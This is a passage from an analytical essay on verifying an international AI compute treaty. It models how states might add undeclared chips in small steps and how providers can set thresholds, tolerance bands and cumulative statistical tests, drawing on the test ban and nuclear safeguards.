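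Economists have long studied whether a reputation for toughness can replace a formal commitment. In 1978 Reinhard Selten described a chain store that faces a fixed number of possible competitors, one after another. The store has no reason to fight the last one, so it has no reason to fight the one before, and by the same logic it never fights. Later work showed that even a small chance that the store is the kind that always fights deters competitors through most of a long game. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds public signals to this game. It shows that full deterrence survives in long games if the signal is not too informative, and fails if the signal is informative enough. A provider that relies on reputation alone therefore depends on conditions it may not control, such as how informative the signals are.

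### The recipient's choice

If the provider does carry out its rule, the recipient has to weigh the gain from a small step against the added risk of losing the benefits it receives. The following model illustrates this comparison but leaves out a great deal.

Let b be the value of a quarter's benefits. Every quarter the recipient takes a step of size s, which earns it g per unit. The probability that the provider revokes in that quarter is p(s). The discount factor d is the weight that the recipient gives to the next quarter relative to this one. Revocation is permanent and ends both the benefits and the gains from cheating. The value V of the whole arrangement to the recipient is this quarter's income plus the discounted value of continuing, if it does continue:

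V = b + gs + d(1 − p(s))V

Solving for V gives

V = (b + gs) / (1 − d(1 − p(s))).

If the recipient complies, s is zero and V is b / (1 − d(1 − p(0))), where p(0) is the probability of a false alarm. A very small step raises income by g per unit. It also raises the probability of revocation by p'(0) per unit, where p'(0) is the slope of p at zero, and what the recipient stands to lose is the discounted value of compliance. The threat therefore deters a first small step only if

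g/b ≤ d p'(0) / (1 − d(1 − p(0))).

Deterring small steps depends on how quickly the risk of revocation starts to rise with the size of the step. A rule that is almost certain to catch a step of 5,000 chips can still fail to deter a step of 50.

Here s is measured in standard errors, so one unit is 1,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example. The errors again follow a bell curve, and the provider revokes whenever its estimate exceeds the threshold. With d = 0.95, the recipient values a benefit a year away at about 81% of one today.

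| Threshold, in standard errors | False alarms per quarter | Value of complying, d = 0.95 | Largest gain per unit deterred, d = 0.95 | Largest gain per unit deterred, d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 10.3b | 1.0b | 1.7b |
| 2 | 2.3% | 14.0b | 0.72b | 1.6b |
| 3 | 0.13% | 19.5b | 0.08b | 0.39b |

At a threshold of 1.645 standard errors, the threat of revocation deters a first step as long as the quarterly gain from 1,000 undeclared chips is no larger than the quarterly benefits that revocation would end. At 3 standard errors, the benefits would have to be about twelve times as large as the gain. The higher threshold almost eliminates false alarms, but it also means that the first few undeclared chips hardly raise the probability of revocation.

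Lowering the threshold increases the deterred gain only until the threshold is near 1.15 standard errors, where the gain peaks at about 1.16b. Below that, honest recipients lose their benefits so often that they have too little reason to comply. The last column of the table shows that patient recipients are easier to deter at every threshold listed. A recipient that thinks it is close to a breakthrough, or expects the agreement to collapse soon, will behave as if d were much lower.

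The model also shows why a cheat would choose small steps. With a threshold of 2 standard errors and a gain of 0.9b per unit, slightly more than the rule deters, a recipient that adds 500 chips a quarter gets a total value of 12.8b, less than the 14.0b it would get by complying. Adding about 110 chips a quarter gives it 14.1b. That advantage is only 1%, and the effort of keeping the chips secret could easily cancel it. The temptation is stronger at a threshold of 3 standard errors. Even with a gain of 0.5b per unit, the recipient then does best by adding about 600 chips a quarter, which raises its total value by 15%.

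If p'(0) is zero, the right-hand side of the condition is also zero, and no benefit is large enough to deter a first step. For example, if the provider's measurement errors never exceeded 1,000 chips and its threshold were 2,000, a recipient could add up to 1,000 chips without any risk. p'(0) can also be zero with perfect instruments, because p(s) is the probability that the provider revokes, which depends on its decision as well as its measurement. If the provider will never revoke over a small breach, p'(0) is zero, so the harm-against-cost argument also affects the recipient's calculation.

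### Uncertainty about the provider's patience

A recipient may not know exactly how much the provider will tolerate. Gieczewski (2023), in the preliminary draft *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, finds that this uncertainty can make the recipient less cautious. In his model, one player (here, the recipient) makes a demand every period, and the other (the provider) either accepts it or ends the relationship for good.

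Jean Tirole showed in 2016 that without random disturbances, the demanding player does best by repeating a single demand. Anyone who finds it intolerable leaves at once, and the demand never grows in small steps. Gieczewski adds small shocks to the other player's willingness to accept, and the demanding player cannot see these shocks in advance. A slight increase in the demand then ends the relationship only if the other player is already close to its limit and suffers an unusually bad shock. Because both must happen together, making an increase smaller reduces its risk more than proportionally. If halving an increase cuts its risk to a quarter, for example, then dividing it into ten parts cuts the total risk to about a tenth.

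The demanding player therefore keeps raising its demand a little at a time. If the other player considers only the present, this continues until the other player leaves. The same happens if the other player looks ahead but is less patient than the demanding player, provided the demanding player can commit to its plan. If the other player is at least as patient, expecting later demands can make it leave early, and this risk discourages the demanding player from making them.

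Without any commitment, a player may also leave over a small increase because it expects much worse to follow. Gieczewski finds that this protection disappears if the player cannot observe the increases perfectly. Measurement error can therefore both hide steps from the provider and weaken its reason to react to those it suspects.

### Large steps and hardware that lasts

The slope condition covers only steps close to zero, so a drafter has to check large ones separately. At a threshold of 1.645 standard errors and a gain of 0.9b per unit, the rule deters every small step. But it doesn't deter a recipient from adding more than about 10,300 chips at once, even if revocation is certain, because the recipient gains more in one quarter than it loses through revocation. The agreement needs other protection against steps that large, such as limits on supply or the power to remove hardware.

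The model also assumes that the gains stop when the benefits do, but chips are durable, and a recipient may keep using them after revocation. At d = 0.95, a gain that lasts forever is worth 20 times as much as the same gain for a single quarter. If the recipient makes one small addition and keeps the chips whatever happens, and the provider's later estimates cover only new additions, the largest gain the rule can deter is a twentieth of the figure in the table. That is about 0.05b per unit at a threshold of 1.645, and 0.004b at a threshold of 3. If inspectors can find and remove the chips after revocation, most of this difference disappears.

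### When only the accumulated stock matters

Some steps bring no gain until there are enough of them. A recipient may have no use for 500 extra chips but be able to attempt a breakout with 4,000. *Recursive Inspection Games* treats nuclear material in this way. Each successful diversion may bring a reward, and the highest comes when the cheat has enough material for a bomb.

In this case the recipient cares about its chance of reaching the total before the provider revokes. With a threshold of 2 standard errors, a recipient that adds all 4,000 in one quarter has a 2.3% chance of escaping revocation. If it adds 500 a quarter for two years, and the provider judges each quarter separately, the chance is 58%. Part of the remaining risk comes from false alarms, since even an honest recipient would have only an 83% chance of keeping its benefits over the same two years. Cheating in small steps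 therefore lowers the recipient's chance of avoiding revocation from 83% to 58%, a relative drop of about 31%.

Steps of 250 lower that figure to 25%. Smaller steps can't bring it below about 20%, because the slope at zero is positive and the small risks add up. With a threshold of 3, the minimum is only 1.8%. If the slope were zero, the recipient could remove the added risk entirely by taking small enough steps, although smaller steps also delay the prize.

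The threat of revocation deters less as the recipient's stock of undeclared chips grows. Suppose a successful breakout is worth 18 quarters of benefits and the recipient can add 500 chips a quarter. With no undeclared chips, it does better to comply, because a breakout is two years away and revocation may come first. But once it holds 2,000, it does better to keep adding chips until it can break out. It might have acquired those 2,000 under an earlier government, or through breaches that the provider let pass. Forgiving an old deviation without removing the hardware therefore makes the next one harder to deter.

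### When the evidence barely depends on one recipient

The slope condition resembles a general result about repeated games. According to what economists call the folk theorem, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, prove a limit on this. They consider signals that hardly respond to any one player's conduct. If a player changes its action, the probability of any given set of signals can change by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a further γ. On a scale where each player's payoff in a period runs from 0 to 1, no player in equilibrium then passes up a one-period gain larger than

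(d / (1 − d)) × (ε + γ).

The reasoning is the same as for the recipient. A player refrains from cheating only because of what it might lose later, and others will barely react to cheating that has little effect on what they observe. As ε and γ approach zero, each player acts almost as if there were no future, and any cooperation that requires a real sacrifice fails.

With d = 0.95, the first factor is 19. Suppose the provider estimates only the world's total stock of undeclared chips, not each recipient's, with a standard error of 100,000. An extra 500 chips changes the probability of any finding by at most 0.2 percentage points. The threat of punishment can then outweigh a gain of at most about 4% of the payoff scale.

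The theorem is much weaker when the provider measures each recipient separately. If the standard error is 1,000 chips, an extra 500 can change the probability of a finding by up to 20 percentage points, depending on the threshold. The theorem's limit then exceeds the whole payoff scale, so it rules nothing out. Pai and colleagues emphasize games with many players, where each player has little effect on the total. For an agreement with many recipients, their result is a strong reason to collect evidence on each recipient instead of relying on global sales or regional electricity use.

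Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) refine the limit in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, deriving a bound on incentives that depends on patience, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary in equilibrium. Their *Repeated games with many players* shows that cooperation in large groups is impossible if the information that monitoring can carry per player is much smaller than the discount rate. More precise monitoring can therefore partly make up for less patient recipients, and vice versa.

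A provider can also use evidence from many quarters. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) restores a version of the folk theorem under imperfect monitoring, in which players test the accumulated record and punish only when a test fails. The tests must control both false alarms and missed breaches. But folk theorems apply to sufficiently patient players, and the limit that Pai and colleagues found still holds for a recipient with a fixed discount factor.

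## Setting the line and the tolerance band

Drafters shape the risk of revocation mainly through the threshold and the width of the tolerance band, the margin around the threshold within which a deviation does not count as a breach. The threshold should reflect how much training or hardware is dangerous, and the band's width should reflect how accurately the provider can measure. A threshold that is right at signing can be wrong two years later, because the same amount of training then produces a more capable model.

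### How a fixed limit loosens

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, a trend called algorithmic progress. Researchers usually express it as the factor by which the computation needed for a given performance falls each year. If the factor is 3, a training run of 10^24 FLOP next year will produce a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP now.

The table shows how two years of progress would affect the 2025 draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The last column uses the drafters' estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP.

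| Progress per year | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after two years, in today's FLOP | Limit that would keep capability constant | Days 16 H100s need to reach that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 324 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the draft. At 3× a year, a recipient that obeyed the limit could match that model well before the two years were up.

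The hardware limit also loosens as training becomes more efficient. At a gain of 6 times a year, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100-equivalents could train a model as capable as today's largest permitted one in about three weeks instead of two years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that governments would have to lower the training threshold and also monitor ever smaller clusters. He thinks limits on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

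Proposals differ widely on where to set the initial limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a training limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Progress of 3 times a year would cover that range in a little over six years.

### How fast methods improve

The commonly used factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The computation needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

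Newer estimates are higher and less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, then worked out how much each model gained from computation and how much from better methods. Their central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. When they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods, they got a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Most of the uncertainty arises because they could measure the effect of computation alone in only three families of models, which imply factors of 4, 5 and 20 a year. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 across published estimates.

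Progress may be slower under a treaty that limits training, since many improvements help only in large runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small model to see how much each contributed. Earlier work had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the difference came from innovations whose advantage grows with computation, above all the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters. A run of 10^24 FLOP is already very large by comparison, so nobody knows how much a limit at that level would slow progress.

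*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers also need computing power to try out new methods, so restricting it may slow them down. The draft treaty also restricts the research itself. Neither measure rules out a sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at once.

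### A falling limit and the bargaining it invites

A treaty can lower the limit case by case or on a schedule written in advance. The 2025 draft does it case by case. The head of its technical body can change the training threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. If the United States and China disagree, the old, looser limit returns. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to calibrate the new limit using capability tests and add a margin because the tests are imprecise.

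Frequent decisions give every party regular chances to renegotiate. A recipient can ask for more benefits before it accepts a lower limit. It will also suspect the provider's motives, since a provider that sells AI services gains customers when limits on others' training tighten. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) predicts disputes over when better training methods have made a threshold obsolete, and warns that opponents of an agreement will present some political demands as engineering requirements.

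Critics of fixed thresholds also have a strong case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computation and danger keeps changing.

A schedule reduces the bargaining by making a falling limit the default. If the treaty lowers the limit by a factor of 3 a year and requires consensus to change that rate, the limit keeps falling during a deadlock. The schedule will be wrong to some extent. If methods really improve by 6 times a year, the limit will be four times too loose after two years, compared with 36 times for a fixed limit. If they improve by only 1.5 times a year, the schedule will be four times too strict after two years, and a fixed limit would have been more accurate, at 2.25 times too loose. Someone who thinks a treaty will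 greatly slow research should therefore prefer a schedule that lowers the limit more slowly.

Small monthly cuts to the limit work better than annual ones. A yearly cut of two-thirds would encourage recipients to start large runs just before it took effect, while a monthly cut of about 9% would give them little reason to hurry. The limit in force when a run starts should apply to the whole run.

The parties would still need a way to respond to a sudden jump, but the evidence of one may be poor. Ho and colleagues tested on artificial data whether their capability scale could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. It usually did so within two or three months, but it also indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average when none had occurred. A signal this prone to false alarms could justify convening the expert panel early, but not cutting the limit automatically.

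Hardware growth is a separate reason to tighten the rules over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that pause frontier development while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. After two years in which computing power doubles every six months, it would need less than six months, leaving the other side less than half as long to respond. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not measurements, but they suggest that a limit on training should come with either a limit on total hardware or inspections that get faster each year.

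### How wide the band should be

The band's main purpose is to prevent false alarms. Suppose a provider reviews each of its ten recipients every quarter, for 40 reviews a year. As before, the standard error is 1,000 H100-equivalents and the errors follow a bell curve. The band begins at zero undeclared chips, and the provider makes a finding when its estimate is above the band.

| Top of the band, in standard errors | False alarms among ten honest recipients | Chance of catching 2,000 undeclared chips in one review | Addition caught with 90% probability |
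|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 2 a year | 64% | 2,900 |
| 2 | 0.9 a year | 50% | 3,300 |
| 3 | 1 in about 18 years | 16% | 4,300 |

With the narrowest band, the provider has an 87% chance of wrongly accusing at least one honest recipient in any given year. If every finding led to revocation, few governments would join. The widest band nearly eliminates wrongful accusations, but a recipient that adds 2,000 chips in a quarter will escape notice five times out of six. As the previous section showed, a high trigger also does much less to deter small steps.

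The figure of one false alarm in 18 years depends heavily on the assumption that measurement errors follow a bell curve. Real errors often include occasional large blunders, such as counting a new building twice. These are commonly modeled with Student's t-distribution, which has a similar shape but more extreme values. With five degrees of freedom and the same standard error, a band of 3 standard errors would produce a false alarm about once in four years. Drafters should test the measurements on sites where they know the true number of chips before choosing a wide band for its low false-alarm rate.

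The right width for the tolerance band also depends on whether a finding leads to questions or to revocation. A nuclear treaty from the 1970s kept these consequences separate by putting small breaches in their own category.

### What the Threshold Test Ban Treaty excused

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, more than ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for a numerical limit on AI training.

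A weapons designer can't predict exactly how powerful an explosion will be, so a test planned at 140 kilotons might exceed the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet side raised this problem in the spring of 1974 and suggested an understanding about mistakes. After further talks in 1974 and 1976, the two governments agreed on a text, which the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces. Both would make every effort to comply fully, but "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. Such breaches would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the treaty's limits.

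The understanding caps how often a party can use the excuse and denies it to a party that exceeded the limit on purpose, even once. It also imposes a duty to consult, which gives the other side a way to respond to a breach that is too small to punish. A provider lacks such a response when it tolerates 500 surplus chips.

The text does not define "slight", and the omission was deliberate, at least on the American side. In the memorandum *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, instructed the American ambassador not to commit to any permissible size of breach. Naming a size would in effect have raised the limit. But without one, nobody could say when a breach had become too large to excuse.

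### The dispute over Soviet yields

The understanding covered errors in predicting a test's yield, but not the other side's errors in measuring it. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of miles away. These estimates were uncertain by about a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could look like one of 75 or 300 kilotons.

The yield estimates might also all have been wrong in the same direction. Seismic waves from Soviet tests passed through different rock from the waves of American tests, so the same size of explosion could produce a stronger or weaker signal, an effect analysts called path bias. In 1977 the Carter administration introduced a correction for it that roughly halved the estimates, according to *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a hostile account from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Tests that had seemed to break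 the limit now appeared to comply. Within a year, the account reports, estimated Soviet yields had nearly doubled, and 15 tests between 1978 and 1984 seemed to be well above 150 kilotons even after the correction.

The report's best argument is that tests at the same site share the same path bias, so analysts can compare their yields even if they can't measure any of them exactly. If the tests of 1976 to 1978 were near 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been near 300. But this comparison gives only the ratio, so the earlier tests could instead have been near 75 kilotons and the later ones near the limit. The Heritage Foundation found that hard to believe, given the Soviet Union's record on other treaties and its interest in large warheads. It also conceded that nobody could disprove Soviet compliance scientifically, and its evidence leaves the charge unproven.

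A tolerance band based on standard errors does not protect against a bias of this kind. Suppose a provider estimates a recipient's chip count from electricity use and assumes 10% too little power per chip. For a recipient with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the estimate will be about 11,000 too high. That is eleven times the standard error in the example, and it will recur every quarter. It would not be sensible to widen the band enough to cover an error this large, and averaging more readings will not remove it.

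The remedy is to calibrate the estimates against cases where the answer is known. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of data on past tests for this purpose, but only after ratification, which took until 1990. The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviet Union could supply false data. A protocol agreed in June 1990 reduced that problem by allowing direct measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those planned above 35. An AI agreement should likewise let inspectors count the chips at a few sites before the provider relies on remote estimates anywhere else. The agreement should also specify how to convert electricity use into a number of chips, and when to revise that conversion. Otherwise, any later correction will look like a way to excuse the recipient or give the provider a pretext.

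### Using the three devices in an AI agreement

Counting findings over a year lets the provider use a narrow band without revoking benefits over a single bad estimate. Suppose the band ends at 1.645 standard errors and the agreement excuses two findings per recipient in a calendar year, but a third leads to a formal finding of breach. Among ten honest recipients, random errors would produce a third finding about once in 200 years. A recipient that added 2,000 chips every quarter would reach three findings within a year 54% of the time. Judging each quarter separately with a band of 3 standard errors would catch that recipient about as often (50%), but with over ten times as many false alarms.

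Waiting for a third finding means the recipient can't be caught before the third quarter, when it already has 6,000 extra chips. If the agreement excused only one finding, it would catch the same recipient 86% of the time, with a false alarm about once in seven years. Like the test ban's allowance, a limit on the number of findings restricts how often breaches occur but not their total size.

Consultation can improve the evidence as well as ease tension. If an estimate is above the band, the provider could ask for a second, independent measurement, such as a count at the suspected site. If the provider makes a finding only when both measurements exceed 1.645 standard errors, false alarms fall from two a year to one in ten years. The chance of detecting 2,000 chips also falls, from 64% to 41%, but it is still far better than the 16% chance with the widest band. The second measurement must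 not share the first one's bias, or it will repeat the same error.

The criterion of intent is harder to transfer from nuclear tests to chips. Nuclear powers usually conducted tests for reasons unrelated to slightly exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. Extra chips are useful in any quantity, so a small excess is less likely to be an accident. A recipient that claims a mistake should have to show how it happened and what it has done to prevent another one.

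Some proposals openly permit a fixed number of exceptions. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) discusses a much lower limit on the size of nuclear tests, with a small quota of larger tests to address concerns about whether existing weapons still worked. A US Senate bill that year would have allowed a few tests of up to 15 kilotons. An AI agreement could similarly allow one declared run a year above the limit. Drafters should keep such a quota separate from the allowance for mistakes, because a party can plan around a quota and will use all of it.

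### Aiming for the top of the band

A recipient that knows it will lose nothing below the top of the band has reason to treat the top as the real limit. Even a government that intends to comply may push close to the line. In his memorandum, Scowcroft confirmed that the United States would test at design yields up to 150 kilotons and asked officials for ways to reduce the chance of exceeding that yield.

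In a hypothetical example, actual yields vary around the design yield with a standard deviation of 10%. If a country designs 20 tests a year at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about ten will exceed it. If it designs them at 130 kilotons, only about one will. A country that tests often near the limit must therefore leave a margin to stay within an allowance of one or two breaches a year. An AI treaty could make this margin explicit. If a developer's training runs vary around its estimates by the same 10%, the treaty could require it to plan no run above about 87% of the limit.

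The tolerance band should allow only for uncertainty about the facts. Suppose the band is 2,000 chips and inspectors count 1,500 surplus chips in a building. The provider is no longer uncertain about those chips, so the recipient should have to declare them or give them up, even though an estimate of 1,500 would not have justified a finding. Without this rule, the recipient would be entitled to keep up to 2,000 extra chips.

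Another remedy is to lower the threshold by the width of the band, so that a recipient at the top of the band has no more capacity than the drafters want to permit. This reduction is separate from any safety margin below the level they consider dangerous. It takes capacity away from honest recipients, so it is more acceptable when the band is narrow. The provider can also check for estimates that repeatedly land just inside the band. These suggest that the recipient is aiming there, because honest errors should fall on both sides of zero.

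### Why the provider can't simply measure better

A smaller standard error would make all of these choices easier, but halving it takes four times as many measurements if the errors are independent. More precise monitoring also usually requires more access, which reveals things that the recipient has legitimate reasons to hide.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this problem with one state that may secretly arm and another that may monitor it. In each period, the first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in weapons. Openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it may give the monitoring state an advantage in a war or an arms race. Monitoring in the model sometimes misses cheating but never flags an honest state, so the model omits the false alarms that a tolerance band is meant to prevent.

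In simplified notation, let t be the chance of detecting an effort to arm in one period and q the chance that the effort succeeds in that period. It costs k. Success would make the cheat better off by G than punishment would, and S is what the agreement is worth to both sides together, compared with punishment. With d as the discount factor, an agreement can deter secret cheating only if

d(q + t(1 − q))S ≥ dqG − k.

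The left side is the most the cheat could lose, weighted by the chance of detection. The right side is the temptation to cheat. With invented values of d = 0.95, S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.1, a cheat with a 10% chance of success per period must face at least a 39% chance of detection. Doubling only the chance of success raises the required chance of detection to 93%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Better training methods would raise the requirement by making a secret AI project quicker.

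The model also sets a maximum level of monitoring, called the security requirement. If monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. The other state expects this and refuses access. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of monitoring is acceptable to both sides. The model implies that if openness carried no security risk, the two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat.

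The evidence comes from three historical settings. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Cold War agreements mostly covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. These cases fit the model well, although negotiations also fail for other reasons and it is hard to isolate any single cause.

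AI hardware falls somewhere in the middle. Daley, who applies the argument to limits on training, notes that a large cluster is easy to see because it needs buildings, electricity and cooling. But it may serve businesses, research laboratories, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so an inspector who checks its workload may learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites matter to the military. Even summary reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and the provider could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

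The recipient's fear is understandable under the 2025 draft treaty. Scher and colleagues say that one advantage of bringing chips together in declared facilities is that the chips become easier to disable. A recipient would give a target list to countries that may attack its data centres if they think it is cheating.

Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have tried such methods on six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government. Daley also warns of a vicious circle in which states restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and politicians use that doubt to demand more access.

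Gan's model suggests there may be little room for an agreement. In his main example, the two countries can sustain a pause for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, but doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start. He counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security cost of exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. If that security cost equaled the cost of monitoring, the total would double and no agreement would be possible in his example.

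Drafters therefore need to settle how much access the recipient will grant before they calculate the band. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

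## Adding up small deviations over time

Nuclear inspectors have long had to look for thefts too small for their instruments to detect. *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems* (Smith, Stirpe and Shipley, 1980), an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, distinguishes abrupt diversion, a single theft of a relatively large amount of nuclear material, from protracted diversion, a series of thefts each small enough to be lost in the measurement error of one check. It describes protracted diversion as usually harder to detect. A recipient that secretly adds 500 chips a quarter follows the same pattern, and the statistical methods that inspectors developed against protracted diversion apply fairly directly to chips.

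### The material balance

Inspectors begin with a piece of bookkeeping. They measure the stock in a plant, add what comes in, subtract what goes out, and compare the result with a new measurement of the stock. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a data centre opens the quarter with 100,000 chips, receives 5,000 and scraps 2,000. It should then hold 103,000. If inspectors find 102,200, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 800 chips.

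With perfect measurements, any MUF above zero would mean a loss. But a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, handles much of the plutonium in solution behind heavy shielding, and every measurement has some error. MUF is therefore almost never exactly zero, and inspectors need a statistical test to decide whether a given value is suspicious.

Traditionally, operators shut the plant down and cleaned it out before measuring the stock, so they could not measure it often. Near-real-time accountancy closes a balance every few days while the plant is running. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, studied a model plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes a balance every five working days. More frequent balances can give earlier warning, but the inspector must choose between testing each balance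 separately and testing their sum.

### Testing the parts or the total

The choice makes a large difference in the running example, where the provider's estimate of each quarter's undeclared additions has a standard error of 1,000. Suppose the provider accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest recipient at some point in two years.

If the provider tests each of the eight quarters separately, it can allow a false-alarm probability of only 0.64% per quarter, which puts the threshold at 2.49 standard errors. An addition of 500 exceeds that threshold 2.3% of the time, so the provider has about a 17% chance of catching the recipient in two years.

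If the provider tests the sum instead, the random errors partly cancel. The standard error of the sum is 1,000 × √8, or about 2,830, and the threshold is 1.645 times that, or about 4,650. The recipient has added 4,000 in all, so the estimated sum exceeds the threshold about 41% of the time.

The advantage grows with time because the total rises in proportion to the number of quarters n, while its standard error rises only with √n. For a recipient that adds s chips a quarter against a standard error of σ, the chance of detection is

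Φ(s√n / σ − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. After four years, the sum gives the provider a 64% chance of catching the recipient. Separate tests with the same overall false-alarm rate give it 19%.

Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, the best test is of the total. Avenhaus and colleagues present the argument as a contest in which the diverter decides how to spread a given total loss over the periods, and the inspector chooses a test without knowing that pattern. Among all tests with the same overall false-alarm probability, testing the total gives the highest guaranteed chance of detection. The diverter's best reply is to take more in periods whose errors are more closely tied to the error of the total. When the errors are independent and equally large, this means taking the same amount in every period.

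A steady 500 a quarter is therefore the worst case for the provider, and no test of these estimates can guarantee more than a 41% chance of detecting a total of 4,000. Separate quarterly tests would catch a recipient that added all 4,000 in one quarter about 94% of the time. But the recipient chooses the pattern, so separate tests guarantee only a 17% chance of detection.

The result assumes that the number of periods is fixed and that the inspector knows the statistical behaviour of the errors. It also assumes that early detection has no value, so a provider that followed it literally would examine nothing until the end of the second year, when the recipient would already have its 4,000 chips.

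A test that forces a verdict after a fixed number of balances can miss a diversion that a little more data would reveal. Smith and colleagues simulated ten balances in which a thief took 25 grams each time. With a threshold of 165 grams, a test of the sum had an 80% chance of detecting the 250 grams taken, but the simulated balances added up to only 152 grams, so the test found nothing. They then applied a sequential probability ratio test, which has an upper line for declaring a diversion and a lower line for declaring that none has occurred. The inspector waits for more data while the running total is between the lines. The total was still between them after ten balances and crossed the upper line after the twelfth.

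### Page's cumulative sum test

The British statistician E. S. Page devised a simpler way to watch a running total. He published it in 1954 for quality control in factories, where a manager wants to let a machine run until it drifts out of adjustment and then stop it quickly. For chips, let x be the provider's estimate of this quarter's undeclared additions. The provider keeps a score S and updates it each quarter:

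S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds the alarm level h. The allowance k is the amount the provider disregards each quarter.

Suppose k = 250 and h = 4,000, or 0.25 and 4 standard errors. If the first three estimates are 1,300, −400 and 1,100, the score goes to 1,050, then 400, then 1,250. Because the score can't fall below zero, the recipient can't build up credit from a run of low estimates to offset later high ones.

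Designers commonly set k halfway between no loss and the pace they most want to catch, which is 500 here. A higher h means fewer false alarms and slower detection. Since the test has no end date, even an honest recipient will set it off eventually, so designers describe its performance by the average time to an alarm. That time has no simple exact formula. The statistician David Siegmund's approximation is

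mean time ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166,

where Δ is the true pace minus k and all quantities are in standard errors. When Δ is zero, the mean time is b². For an honest recipient, Δ is −0.25 and b is 5.166, which gives about 77 quarters, or 19 years. With ten honest recipients, the provider would have a false alarm roughly every two years.

The table compares Page's test with a test that judges each quarter separately. The second test uses a threshold of 2.23 standard errors, which gives it the same average time to a false alarm as Page's test.

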